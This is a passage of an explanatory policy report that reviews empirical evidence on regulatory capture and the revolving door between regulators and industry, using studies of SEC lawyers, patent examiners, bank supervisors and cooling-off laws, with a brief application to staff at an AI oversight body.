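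The result may not extend to officials with more discretion. A commissioner voting on a new policy has far more room for personal judgement than an inspector who finds a blocked fire exit, because the inspector applies a written standard and colleagues can check the report. Jeffrey Cohen's study of US Federal Communications Commission decisions from 1955 to 1974, which Veltrop and de Haan cite, found that commissioners from the industry supported its interests more throughout their time in office. This fits Adolph's argument that backgrounds matter most when officials are free to act on their preferences.

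Industry experience can also benefit the public. Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door*, studied everyone who served on 17 US regulatory commissions between 1887 and 2000. The results supported the idea that agencies recruit from industry to learn how to regulate it and to gain its cooperation. But Katic also found that when the US Department of Agriculture reviewed genetically modified crops from 1995 to 2010, companies with ties to its officials received more favourable treatment while those officials were in post. The main outcome measured was approval time, and a quick approval may be the right decision if the crop is safe.

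Keeping industry recruits out would not prevent cultural capture. As Veltrop and de Haan note, Kwak points to group membership, status and social circle, but also to technically complex issues and an industry purpose that officials can share. Someone who has never worked for a frontier AI developer could still admire its researchers, have studied with them and depend on their explanations.

### Two supervisors instead of one

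A government can also divide authority between two regulators, so that a firm has to influence both. Suppose a bank would gain 10 if a problem in its accounts stayed hidden, and each supervisor would want favours worth 6 to keep quiet. The bank would come out ahead if it had to buy only one supervisor's silence, but buying both would take favours worth 12, which is more than it would gain. Each supervisor may also see only part of the bank's business, in which case neither can promise that the problem will stay hidden.

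Fraccaroli, in *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans*, tested this idea with data on 116 countries from 1970 to 2016. He grouped countries by who supervised their banks. In 2016, it was the central bank alone in 66% of countries, a separate agency in 21%, and both in 13%. He counted supervision as shared only if both institutions did the same job. Germany and China met this condition. Fraccaroli explains that the United Kingdom did not, because one of its authorities checks that banks are financially sound and the other checks how they treat customers.

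Fraccaroli measured the risk of capture with an indicator of how well each country controls corruption. Across all countries, the link between shared supervision and the share of loans that were bad was only weakly significant after he accounted for worldwide changes over time. In countries with an above-average risk of capture, that share was roughly five percentage points lower where supervision was shared, but shared supervision made no significant difference in countries with a lower risk.

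Fraccaroli also examined banks' capital, because a lenient supervisor may let banks hide bad loans. Where the risk of capture was high, banks held more capital under shared supervision, which is consistent with strict supervision.

In a country where 12% of loans are bad, a fall of five percentage points would bring the share down to 7%. That is a far larger difference than Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth later linked to a one-unit rise in supervisors' legal independence. The analysis compares each country with itself over time, and few countries ever changed their system. Fraccaroli points out that this makes it less likely that bad loans caused the changes. However, it also means that a handful of countries may drive the result. He describes the result as a correlation. The main analysis covered between 88 and 94 countries, rather than 116.

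Shared supervision can also cause delays that let a bank take more risks, because two supervisors may disagree, duplicate each other's work or each wait for the other to act. A country with little corruption would have these problems without any clear benefit, at least on this evidence.

The corruption indicator mainly reflects the use of public power for private gain, so the finding is most relevant to bribes and other favours. A second supervisor makes these more expensive. It would do much less against an outlook shared with industry, because supervisors that recruit from the same few firms and rely on the same experts may both already agree with the firm they oversee.

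## Do officials who may later work for industry regulate more leniently?

Some officials favour particular firms that might hire them, but the prospect of an industry job does not seem to make officials more lenient overall. In several studies, officials who later left for industry had been tougher than their colleagues. The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from studies of US patent examiners, and the most direct evidence of toughness comes from studies of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. These findings are compatible because an official can be tough in most cases and still go easy on a possible employer.

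### What makes a former official worth hiring

The quid pro quo hypothesis is that officials regulate firms leniently so that those firms will hire them later. The human capital hypothesis is that officials who want industry jobs regulate more rigorously, because firms pay for proven skill.

If officials trade favours for jobs, they should treat a future employer more leniently than other firms before they leave, especially while it is recruiting, and more of them should leave for industry when enforcement is lax. If firms instead hire officials for their skill, those hired should have stronger records than those who stay, and more should leave when enforcement is strict. After the move, a firm that hired for skill should comply better or take fewer risks, whereas a firm that hired in return for a favour has already had its benefit.

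Suppose an industry job pays $200,000 a year more than an official earns now. Going easy on firms raises the official's chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, while a record of skilled enforcement raises it by 15. Counting one year's pay, leniency adds 0.10 × $200,000 = $20,000 to the official's expected pay, and skilled enforcement adds 0.15 × $200,000 = $30,000. An official who cared only about pay and could not do both would therefore enforce the rules well.

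Now suppose that firms care more about favours, so that leniency raises the chance of an offer by 20 points and a strong record raises it by only 10. Leniency is then worth $40,000 and skilled enforcement $20,000, and the same official would go easy. In general, the advantage of enforcing well is

(s − f) × W,

where W is the pay gap, s is the increase in the chance of an offer from a record of skill, and f is the increase from favours. The sign depends only on whether s or f is larger. A wider pay gap strengthens whichever incentive is already winning, so high industry salaries do not in themselves imply that officials will be lenient.

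*Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) gives two reasons why the prospect of an industry job might improve regulation. The skills an official acquires to qualify for the job may also make them a better regulator. And if employers cannot observe ability directly, an official may regulate aggressively to demonstrate it. But the prospect can make regulation worse when firms want influence over the agency instead of expertise, because officials then have reason to spend their time making contacts.

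Che also argues that tolerating some collusion can help the government, because officials who hope to gain by hiding violations have a reason to look for them. In a hypothetical example, an official finds 20% of violations when there is nothing to gain, but 50% when there is a chance of a deal with the firm. If half the deals fall through, the government learns of 25% of violations, up from 20%. If only a fifth fall through, it learns of 10%, and the collusion does harm.

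In Che's model, the official and the firm deal with each other only once. De Chiara and Schwarz's model depends on repeated dealings, and a bribe would not work in it. Later officials can see whether the firm gave an official a promised job, but not whether it paid a promised bribe, so the firm would have no reason to pay after the official's report. If it paid beforehand, the official could keep the money and still report truthfully.

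Their model also limits how large a reward the firm can credibly promise. In the earlier example, a product earns the firm 10 and has a one-in-five chance of being unsafe. If officials can almost always hide proof of danger, their silence is worth an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 per product to the firm. The most the firm can credibly offer above a normal salary is about δ × 2, where δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the firm values its next dealing with the agency relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, the firm can promise 1.8, which is enough to win over an official who would want at least 1 to make up for the risk or guilt of hiding evidence. If δ is 0.4, the firm can promise only 0.8, and the official reports the danger. Favours should therefore be more common where the same firms come before the agency repeatedly.

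Closer relations between firms and officials do not always hurt the public. Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, shows that the prospect of later industry jobs can help regulators and utilities cooperate in ways that lead the utilities to invest more.

### Lawyers who sue companies

DeHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31% had left for private law firms, 11% had left for other employers and 58% were still at the SEC. To judge how tough each lawyer had been, they recorded the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Charging a chief executive usually provokes a harder fight and can antagonise influential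 people.

Lawyers who later joined law firms differed little from the rest. They obtained larger damages in cases where the SEC collected any, but their cases were no more likely to involve parallel criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. A clearer pattern appeared when deHaan and colleagues looked at which law firms had hired the lawyers. They counted how often each firm had defended a client in the sample, reasoning that firms with more such cases would value SEC experience more.

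Moving from the median to the 75th percentile on this count, roughly from one case to two, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. The last result was significant only at the 10% level.

The lawyers who left may have been more able, and they were more likely to have degrees from elite universities. The results held after controls for education, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving, but ability is hard to measure and may still explain part of the difference. Even if it does, closing off these careers could make it harder for the SEC to recruit such lawyers.

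A more serious gap is that the study covers only cases the SEC decided to bring. An official who wanted to do a company a favour would do best to drop the investigation before anyone outside heard of it, and the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigated but never charged. DeHaan and colleagues tried to address this indirectly. They reasoned that lawyers could hardly drop a heavily publicised case, so any leniency in those cases would have to appear in the charges or damages. They found no such leniency, which is reassuring but is little evidence about cases that received less publicity.

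There were also signs of favours where contacts matter most. On some measures, enforcement was weaker among SEC lawyers who worked in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials, and then joined firms that specialised in SEC cases. It was also weaker among those who joined specialist firms that already employed many former SEC staff. This fits Che's distinction between firms that want expertise and firms that want influence.

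### Examiners who grant patents

Favours are easier to detect at the US Patent and Trademark Office, because each examiner decides many applications from many firms. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies about a million decisions from 2001 onwards. The office sends each application to a specialised unit, which assigns it more or less at random to one of its examiners. A supervisor must approve the examiner's decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann call this mostly a "rubber stamp".

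Many patent examiners leave to join the law firms that file the applications. In 2024, an examiner with two years' experience typically earned between $75,000 and $104,000, while a patent attorney could start at up to $160,000. The cover page of every letter from the patent office shows the examiner's name and the law firm's address, so each side knows who it is dealing with.

In simplified form, Tabakovic and Wollmann estimated

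grant rate = a + b + cH,

where a is the examiner's usual grant rate, b is how much better or worse than average the law firm usually does, and H is 1 if that firm later hired that examiner and 0 otherwise. Suppose an examiner usually grants 65% of applications and a firm usually does 5 points better than average. If the examiner grants 80% of that firm's applications and later joins it, c is 10 points. Generous examiners and good law firms cannot produce this result on their own, because a and b already account for them.

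Patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points (12.6% to 17.6%) higher for their future employers. The lower estimate is from the comparison controlling for both the examiner and the firm.

An examiner might instead have come to admire a firm because its applications were good, and then both granted them and applied for a job there. Several further results make this less likely:

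- Examiners were also more generous to firms they did not join but might have. They granted about 5 points more patents to other law firms in the same postal district as their future employer.
- The favour to future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong private hiring and 7.4 points in years of weak hiring.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to law firms near the universities they had attended, which is where they tended to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the office did not.

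The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also seem to have been worse. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, but their coefficients are in logarithms and imply falls of about 19% to 24%. The examiners also let future employers claim more. Examination normally narrows a patent's shortest independent claim by adding about 65 words of qualification, but it added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words to these patents.

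This is strong evidence of favouritism. Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that an examiner may simply avoid annoying someone who will soon decide on the examiner's job application, which requires no conspiracy. But the method compares how the same examiner treats different firms, so it cannot be used to determine whether the hope of a job makes examiners work harder on everything.

For example, an examiner with no prospect of a law firm job might reject 60 of every 100 weak applications. The prospect of a job might make the same examiner study harder and reject 75 of every 100 from other firms, but only 65 of every 100 from the firm the examiner hopes to join. The method would measure a favour of 10 points, even though that firm is treated more strictly than it would be if examiners could never leave. If the examiner instead rejected only 50 of every 100 from that firm, the method would measure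 a favour of 25 points, and the firm would be treated more leniently than if examiners could never leave. A government therefore can't use the size of the favour alone to decide whether to stop examiners from leaving.

Some evidence suggests that the examiners who left were good at their jobs. Excluding patents granted to future employers and nearby firms, the patents they granted received roughly 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to infer much from this, but they cite it as a reason for caution about restricting the jobs officials can take after leaving.

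Emery and Faccio's *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites Elisabeth Kempf's study of 245 analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's. Kempf found that investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts than lenient ones, but that an analyst who had been lenient towards a particular bank was more likely to get a job there. Both skill and favours can therefore help an analyst get hired. Moody's is a private company, however, so its analysts' incentives are not quite those of public officials.

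### Bank regulators and the firms that hire them

Researchers studying bank regulators have mostly had to work with totals. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US federal or state bank regulators at some point over 25 years. They compared departures with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop a practice or the loss of deposit insurance.

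More people left regulators for the private sector when and where enforcement was strict, the opposite of what the quid pro quo hypothesis predicts. The pattern also appeared in comparisons between states within the same year, so the national economy cannot explain it. Even more people joined regulators during strict periods.

Lucca and colleagues rightly call this evidence "admittedly naïve". A bank under pressure from its regulator needs staff who understand the rules, and it may hire former officials whether or not they were strict. The totals also cannot show whether an official was lenient with one particular bank. Still, the study makes it unlikely that lax enforcement is how officials usually get jobs at banks.

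The same CVs show why regulators worry about keeping staff. The most educated employees left soonest. About 88% of the people who joined a bank regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only 64% of those who joined two decades later did.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), by Shive and Forster, studied US financial firms that hired former regulators as executives or directors between 2001 and 2015. The firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry when the hires were announced. Investors could have expected either better management or gentler treatment from regulators, and the rise alone does not show which.

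The firms' later behaviour is more informative. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level. Firms also borrowed less and paid lower dividends. None of this happened when a firm hired someone from an agency that did not regulate it. Shive and Forster suggest that firms often hire former officials because they need to reduce their risks, perhaps at the regulator's request. If so, strict supervision may have caused both the hire and most of the fall in risk. Either way, a firm that had gained lenient treatment through the hire would have had no obvious reason to become safer.

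Shive and Forster found little evidence of fewer enforcement actions or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. But they could examine only public enforcement, and much of bank supervision is confidential. They therefore conclude only that any exchange of favours "is not flagrant".

### Costs without a favour

Officials may also favour complex rules because firms will later pay for people who understand them, a motive Lucca and colleagues call "regulatory schooling". Brezis calls this knowledge, together with officials' contacts, "bureaucratic capital" and argues, in a theoretical model, that the revolving door produces too much of it and slows economic growth. An official with this motive might look strict while serving a future career at the public's expense.

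Research by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang on the heads of 50 US federal agencies from 2000 to 2022 offers some evidence that heads with revolving-door careers regulate more strictly than others. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) reports that agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under these heads, and that the penalties were 486% higher. Rules issued under them were also 45% to 60% more likely to be of above-median complexity, judged by length and by the number of words such as "must" and "if". The sample size is unclear, because the research gives it as roughly 500 people in one place and 1,338 in another.

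These heads were evidently active, which counts against the simplest version of capture. But the large gap in penalties may depend on a few very large settlements, and a case can take so long that one head starts it and another announces the settlement. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) also counts as revolving-door regulators only people who worked in the private sector both before and after running the agency. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of hoping for an industry job from the effect of having had one.

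Another study, by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, points the other way. According to Emery and Faccio, it found that officials who later left for the private sector issued fewer rules than those who stayed, and that their rules cost less to comply with. The lower cost could mean that the rules protected the public less or that they were better written.

Government contracts show more directly how the public can lose after an official leaves. Emery and Faccio traced the careers of about 420,000 people in top positions at 12,869 firms from 2000 to 2018, and found that half the firms employed someone who had worked for a US executive agency. When a firm appointed someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its yearly chance of winning a contract from that agency rose by 74% to 87%.

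Firms were also 75% more likely to win a contract in the year before the appointment, as the quid pro quo hypothesis predicts. But the effect was no stronger for the most powerful officials, and a firm may have hired someone to help carry out a contract it had just won. Emery and Faccio therefore think firms mainly pay for knowledge, in which they include personal connections.

That knowledge cost the government money. Firms with former officials were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts and obtained price increases that were 24% larger. ProMarket's *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025) puts the total extra cost at $30 billion. Buying goods differs from regulating, but a former bank supervisor could similarly use inside knowledge to help a bank resist an inspection.

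Officials sometimes sell decisions for jobs. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official, inflated the price of a $23.5 billion lease of aircraft from Boeing, her future employer. She pleaded guilty to a corruption offence and went to prison. Proven cases like hers cannot show how often this happens, because careful officials leave no evidence.

### Leniency that needs no job offer

Leniency that comes from an official's past ties to industry can look much like leniency given in the hope of a future job. In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) studied more than 250 SEC accountants and over 19,000 of their reviews of company accounts. Most had previously worked for one of the four largest accounting firms, which also audit most public companies. When accounts later turned out to contain an error, review teams were about 30% less likely to have caught it if a member had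 once worked for the company's auditor. If other teams caught 20 out of 100 such errors, these teams would catch about 14.

The study measures the influence of past jobs rather than future ones, but it helps interpret other results. Toynbee writes in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that the effect appears even where the official has "no personal stake, no financial incentive". The connection was also indirect, since the reviewers checked the accounts of their old firm's clients. The effect faded over several years, as one would expect if officials gradually adopted the SEC's outlook.

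Money may still have played a part, however. An accountant may hope to return to the old firm, and that hope could fade over the same years. Studies of future jobs have the reverse problem, because an official may have favoured a firm out of friendship and joined it for the same reason. This problem affects studies of patent examiners less, because most examiners come straight from university and have no former employer to favour.

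### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they examine different kinds of work.

| Officials | Work examined | Typical later employer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC lawyers (deHaan and colleagues) | A few public lawsuits each | Law firms that defend companies | Tougher if they later joined specialist firms |
| Patent examiners (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | Many routine applications, decided largely alone | Law firms that file applications | More lenient towards future employers |
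| Bank regulators (Lucca and colleagues) | Severe orders against banks | Private firms, including banks | More departures when enforcement was strict |
| Agency heads (Duchin and colleagues) | Published rules and penalties | Firms in many industries | More enforcement and more complex rules |

Lawsuits let officials display skill. An SEC lawyer who builds a difficult case against a chief executive demonstrates the knowledge of SEC litigation that future employers need. A patent examiner shows little skill by rejecting an application, because examiners initially reject at least part of most applications. But approving one saves the applicant's law firm work and pleases the client.

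Visibility also matters, because an official hoping to be rewarded for a favour needs the future employer to notice it and everyone else to miss it. A law firm learns of a patent approval at once and hardly anyone else will ever read the file, whereas a weak settlement in a famous fraud case would attract journalists and members of Congress. Insurance supervision may resemble patent approval in this way. Emery and Faccio cite Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva's finding that 38% of US state insurance commissioners moved into the industry after their terms between 2000 and 2018, and that those who moved had been more lenient in overseeing insurers' finances.

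Future employers also differ in their interests. A firm that defends companies against the SEC does not pay the damages itself, and hiring a feared prosecutor may attract clients. A bank that hires its own supervisor bears the costs of strict supervision directly, so it might put more weight on favours.

How often officials and firms deal with each other also matters. In Tabakovic and Wollmann's data, at least six law firms filed more than 10,000 patent applications each, so their examiners could learn from many earlier hires. The median lawyer who left the SEC joined a firm that had defended only one case in the sample. This fits De Chiara and Schwarz's prediction that favours need repeated dealings. But the SEC lawyers who joined the firms with the most cases were the toughest, so frequent contact does not lead to leniency where the employer values skill more.

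These differences make a single rule for all officials hard to defend. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) similarly argue in *Leave the Door Open?* that the revolving door should be judged by its context. Of the 6,430 directors and executives of large US companies in the S&P 500 in their data, summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, 495 had worked in government. Many came from the armed forces and the Federal Reserve, but few or none from the Federal Trade Commission or the Environmental Protection Agency. Only 128 had stayed in the sector they worked on in government. However, the data cover only top positions, so they miss the inspectors and engineers who leave for ordinary jobs, and those moves may matter most for daily supervision.

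An AI oversight body could combine features of the patent office and the SEC. If its staff confidentially test unreleased models for a few frontier developers that they deal with repeatedly and might like to join, the conditions favour quiet leniency. But those developers also need people who can find dangerous flaws in a model, and a tester who finds one that the company missed demonstrates that skill convincingly. Which incentive is stronger would depend on what the developers reward, and nobody has yet measured that.

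### Evidence from other countries

Most of this evidence is American, and it may not apply in countries where officials change jobs less often or where ministries have more control over their careers. The few results from other countries are as mixed as the American ones.

Barbosa and Straub studied officials who bought supplies for Brazil's health service. As De Chiara and Schwarz summarise the results, officials who later joined private suppliers had paid lower prices while in government, which suggests that the suppliers valued good negotiators. Moves from industry into government were more worrying, because officials who came from a supplier bought more from it and paid more.

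German companies faced fewer enforcement actions after they appointed serving regulators to their boards, according to a study by Jonas Heese that Duchin and Wang cite. Because these officials hold both positions at the same time, the company has more than a hope of future favours. Luechinger and Moser found that companies' share prices rose when they appointed former European commissioners, and rose more when the commissioner came straight from office. As with Shive and Forster's American firms, investors may have been responding to knowledge, contacts or a past favour.

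The available studies of Europe's financial authorities cover where officials come from more than what they do before leaving. Coroado and Magalhães recorded board members of Portugal's financial agencies moving into industry, but those moves do not show that the members had been lenient. Testing for leniency would require linking each person's decisions to a later employer, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did, and supervisors rarely publish decisions in enough detail.

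In Japan, many senior officials have retired to jobs at banks and other companies that their ministries oversaw, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Ministries traditionally helped to arrange these jobs, so a bank might hire a retired official to reward the whole ministry, and younger officials would have reason to protect the arrangement for their own retirement. But a ministry could also send a trusted former official to keep watch over a weak bank. If banks with retired officials had more bad loans, either supervisors could have been lenient with them or the ministry could have chosen the banks most in need of help.

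## Do cooling-off periods, higher pay and rotation reduce the risk?

Cooling-off periods seem to keep some officials out of industry jobs, but there is little evidence that they improve regulation for long. Officials can often arrange their careers to avoid the restrictions. Cooling-off periods probably also deter some good candidates, although the best evidence for this is about commissioners and legislators rather than technical staff. The evidence on pay and rotation is more indirect.

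### What each rule restricts

| Rule | How it should reduce capture | Main cost | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on working for regulated firms | A promised job is worth less if the official has to wait for it | People who want an industry career may not apply | Wait, or join a consultancy the ban does not cover |
| Ban on representing firms before the former agency | Firms cannot buy access to the official's old colleagues | Lower, because the official can still take the job | Advise the firm behind the scenes |
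| Recusal on entry | New recruits do not judge their former employers | Fewer people are available for each case | Influence colleagues informally |
| Higher public pay | Industry jobs are less tempting | Public money | Firms raise their offers |
| Rotation between firms | Inspectors have less time to grow close to one firm | Inspectors lose knowledge of the firm | Favour any firm that might hire them |

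Employment bans and representation bans on former officials address different problems. If a bank promises an examiner a job for ignoring bad loans, a two-year employment ban delays the reward. A representation ban does not, because the bank has already received the favour and can give the examiner other work. Representation bans are more useful against a bank that hires former examiners to influence their old colleagues.

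US federal law mainly restricts former officials from representing others before the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments*. For a year after leaving, senior officials may not contact their former agency on anyone else's behalf, on any subject. A former senior SEC lawyer can therefore immediately join a firm that defends companies against the SEC and help its lawyers prepare, but cannot attend their meetings with SEC staff during that year. Officials must also withdraw from relevant matters while they negotiate for a job, as Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains.

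### How common the rules are

The OECD's *The governance of sector regulators* covers 163 regulators of energy, communications, transport and water in 47 countries, using 2018 data. Most limited the jobs that board members or agency heads could take after their terms, often through a cooling-off period, but only a minority had rules about where they could have worked before.

Rules for staff are less common. The OECD's *Equipping Agile and Autonomous Regulators* reports that, in a 2021 survey covering 31 countries, 48% of regulators restricted the later jobs of senior managers below board level, and 27% restricted those of middle and junior staff. Regulators in France, Estonia and Poland covered at least some junior staff, while those in Germany, Spain and Sweden did not restrict even senior managers. In 2022, Mexico's Supreme Court struck down the restriction on senior managers at the country's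 regulators. Outside regulation, *Regulating lobbying activities to protect competition* (Vitale and Bitetti, 2026) found that half of 47 countries had no mandatory cooling-off period for policymakers.

The OECD recommends lighter rules for junior staff, because their moves can spread knowledge between regulators and industry. But Tabakovic and Wollmann's findings on patent examiners suggest that seniority is a poor guide to who has the opportunity to do favours.

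### Electricity prices after a ban

In the United States, state commissions approve the prices that electricity companies charge. A commissioner who hoped to work for one of those companies might allow higher prices, so a "revolving-door" law that restricts such moves should lower prices. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, tested this with data from 1960 to 1996, when many states adopted their first revolving-door law. The laws covered state employees in general and almost never mentioned utility commissioners, so electricity prices were probably not the reason legislatures passed them.

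Law and Long compared price changes in states that passed a law with changes over the same years in states without one. They also controlled for fuel costs, income, politics and each state's existing price trend.

Averaged over all the years after adoption, the laws had no significant effect on prices charged to factories, shops or homes. When Law and Long estimated each year separately, factory prices were 5% to 9% lower in each of the first four years, with no significant effect after that. Prices for shops and homes did not fall significantly in any year after adoption.

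Law and Long suggest that large industrial customers gained influence over commissioners when the electricity companies lost some. These customers were well organised and could perhaps still hire former commissioners. The companies may then have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign contributions, or rising costs may have forced commissioners to allow higher prices.

Even the temporary fall is uncertain. The figures of 5% to 9% use prices more than five years before the law as the benchmark. Industrial prices were already about 3% to 4% below that benchmark in the five years before the law, though the difference was not statistically significant. Measured from the year before the law, the fall was only about 1% to 5%. It is also unclear whether the effect disappeared, because the estimate for the sixth year onwards was 5% below the benchmark but too imprecise to distinguish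 from zero.

The laws seem to have affected careers more than prices. Among 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005, those barred by law from working on their previous cases were about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job. They had also served about three years less, in a job where the average tenure was 6.6 years. Law and Long advise caution because the sample is small. The comparison is also between states, which may differ in other ways.

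### Officials who stay below the threshold

The one-year US ban on contacting a former agency applies only to officials whose basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses this rule to study how much officials value their freedom to work for industry later. If they value it, some should turn down pay rises and promotions to stay just below the threshold.

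Kalmenovitz and colleagues obtained about 22 million yearly pay records of federal employees from 2004 to 2021. For each agency, they fitted a smooth curve to the salaries further from the threshold to predict how many people should earn just below or just above it. They accounted for the clustering of salaries at the top of each pay grade. Of the 166 agencies tested, 33 had significantly more people just below the threshold than predicted.

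In those agencies, about 49% of the officials who had reason to stay below the threshold did so, each giving up about $6,400 a year. The paper reports this as 7.4% of their potential pay, but that percentage is based on the average federal salary. For an official near the threshold, $6,400 is less than 4% of potential pay.

SEC staff were exempt from the ban until 2013, and their salaries clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended. This is strong evidence that officials were reacting to the ban.

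In the simplest version of the paper's model, the largest share of pay an official would give up to avoid the ban is

λθτ / (r − μ).

- λ (lambda) is the yearly chance of an outside job offer.
- θ (theta) is the value of the outside job relative to the present one.
- τ (tau) is the share of later private earnings that the ban would cost.
- r is the rate at which the official discounts future income, and μ (mu) is the yearly growth in pay.

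For example, suppose λ is 5%, θ is 1.2 and r − μ is 6%. If the ban costs one year's earnings out of 25, τ is 0.04, and the official would give up 0.05 × 1.2 × 0.04 / 0.06 = 4% of pay to avoid it. A two-year ban would double τ and raise this to as much as 8%. A longer ban therefore encourages more officials to avoid it.

The ban may also have affected enforcement. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared SEC lawyers who earned within $5,000 of the threshold between 2010 and 2017. After the ban began, lawyers just above the threshold brought more enforcement actions relative to those just below it, particularly cases that defendants contested. The researchers conclude that the prospect of industry jobs makes officials lenient, whereas deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who joined specialist firms had been tougher.

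However, the ban also changed who was in each group. The share of these lawyers below the threshold rose from 64% to 94%, so the few who stayed above it may have been those least interested in leaving. The ban could therefore have separated stricter lawyers from more lenient ones without making anyone stricter.

The agencies where salaries clustered also tended to be more independent of politicians. More of them could issue rules without White House review or file lawsuits on their own. Firms may simply want to hire former officials from agencies with these powers, so independence itself need not be the cause. Still, protection from politicians and strong ties to the industry job market often occur together.

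Congress had a similar experience with its own staff. A 2007 law barred staff who earned at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers for a year. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that staff then kept their pay below that level. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite research by Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman showing that fewer covered staff became lobbyists, while demand rose for staff the law did not cover. A ban based on an official's duties instead of salary would be harder to avoid.

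### Do strict rules drive specialists away?

People with the most valuable skills lose the most when a regulator restricts their later careers. For this reason, Elisabeth Kempf, who studied analysts at Moody's, warned in an article by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business that a cooling-off period for financial regulators might be harmful. Many regulators already struggle to recruit, so losing applicants would make their shortages worse. In the OECD's survey, only 28% of regulators could recruit enough qualified people for every kind of post, and 21% could not recruit enough overall. Those with difficulties often lacked people with IT and data science skills.

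Several findings support the objection. Earlier in their careers, the federal officials who stayed below the pay threshold had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues, so the ban seems to matter most to people an agency would want to keep. In *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, Law and Long (2011) found that commissioners in states with revolving-door laws had less expertise. They also cite an account that several lawyers left New York's state government after it introduced restrictions on later jobs in 1987.

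Evidence from politics is consistent with this. In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) studied US state legislatures as these laws spread and found that fewer new candidates ran for office where the laws applied. The decline was particularly strong among independents and moderates. Sitting legislators became less likely to leave, whereas the commissioners Law and Long studied served shorter terms. One possible reason for the difference is that, for commissioners barred from later working on cases they handled, each year in office adds to the work they must avoid.

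None of these studies tracked applications for technical jobs before and after a rule changed. Governors or voters choose most commissioners, and legislators have to win elections, so both groups differ from engineers who apply for a post. The objection is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect for specialists is uncertain.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that the federal ban has a very small effect. In their simulations, extending it to two years would reduce the number of people willing to work for the government by 0.13% and leniency by 0.5%. Doubling the expected penalty for leniency through stronger internal checks would cut leniency by about 50% and the number of willing workers by 4.1%. They assume that leniency leads to a better-paid job, and they estimate how many people would join but not how skilled they would be. The ban they model restricts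 representation, so a ban on employment could deter many more people from joining.

### Narrower and paid restrictions

A ban limited to representation should deter fewer specialists from working for a regulator. An engineer who leaves to design products may never need to contact the old agency, so the ban would affect them much less than a lawyer whom firms hire mainly for access to former colleagues. The laws that Fisman and colleagues studied restricted only representation and still reduced the number of candidates for the legislature. But former legislators often sell their contacts, so the effect on engineers would probably be smaller.

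A regulator could also pay departing staff during a cooling-off period. Average staff turnover in the OECD's survey was 10% a year. If three in ten leavers wanted to join regulated firms, paying each of them a full year's salary would add 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% to the payroll. Many regulators could afford this, but it would replace only the public salary, not the higher one the firm was offering. It also would not stop skills from going out of date during the year, which is a serious drawback in a field such as AI, or prevent a firm from rewarding a favour a year later.

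De Chiara and Schwarz propose a conditional ban instead. In their model, an official may join a firm only after reporting evidence against it. Officials therefore cannot get a job at the firm by staying silent, while those who find problems can still use their skills in industry. The same principle can determine the length of a cooling-off period, and De Chiara and Schwarz doubt that one length would suit every agency.

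The proposal is only theoretical and has two weaknesses. De Chiara and Schwarz acknowledge that a firm might neglect safety so that officials find problems and the firm can hire them. The rule would also punish an honest official who found no problem because there was none. The rule might work better if it depended on the quality of an official's work, as judged by colleagues with no link to the firm.

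### Recusal for new recruits

Requiring new officials to recuse themselves from matters involving their past employer doesn't restrict where they can work later, so it should deter fewer applicants than a cooling-off period. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* describes officials from large accounting firms who helped the US Treasury draft tax rules that benefited their former clients, then returned to those firms with promotions and higher pay. Recusal could have kept them from working on those rules, whether loyalty or the hope of returning influenced them.

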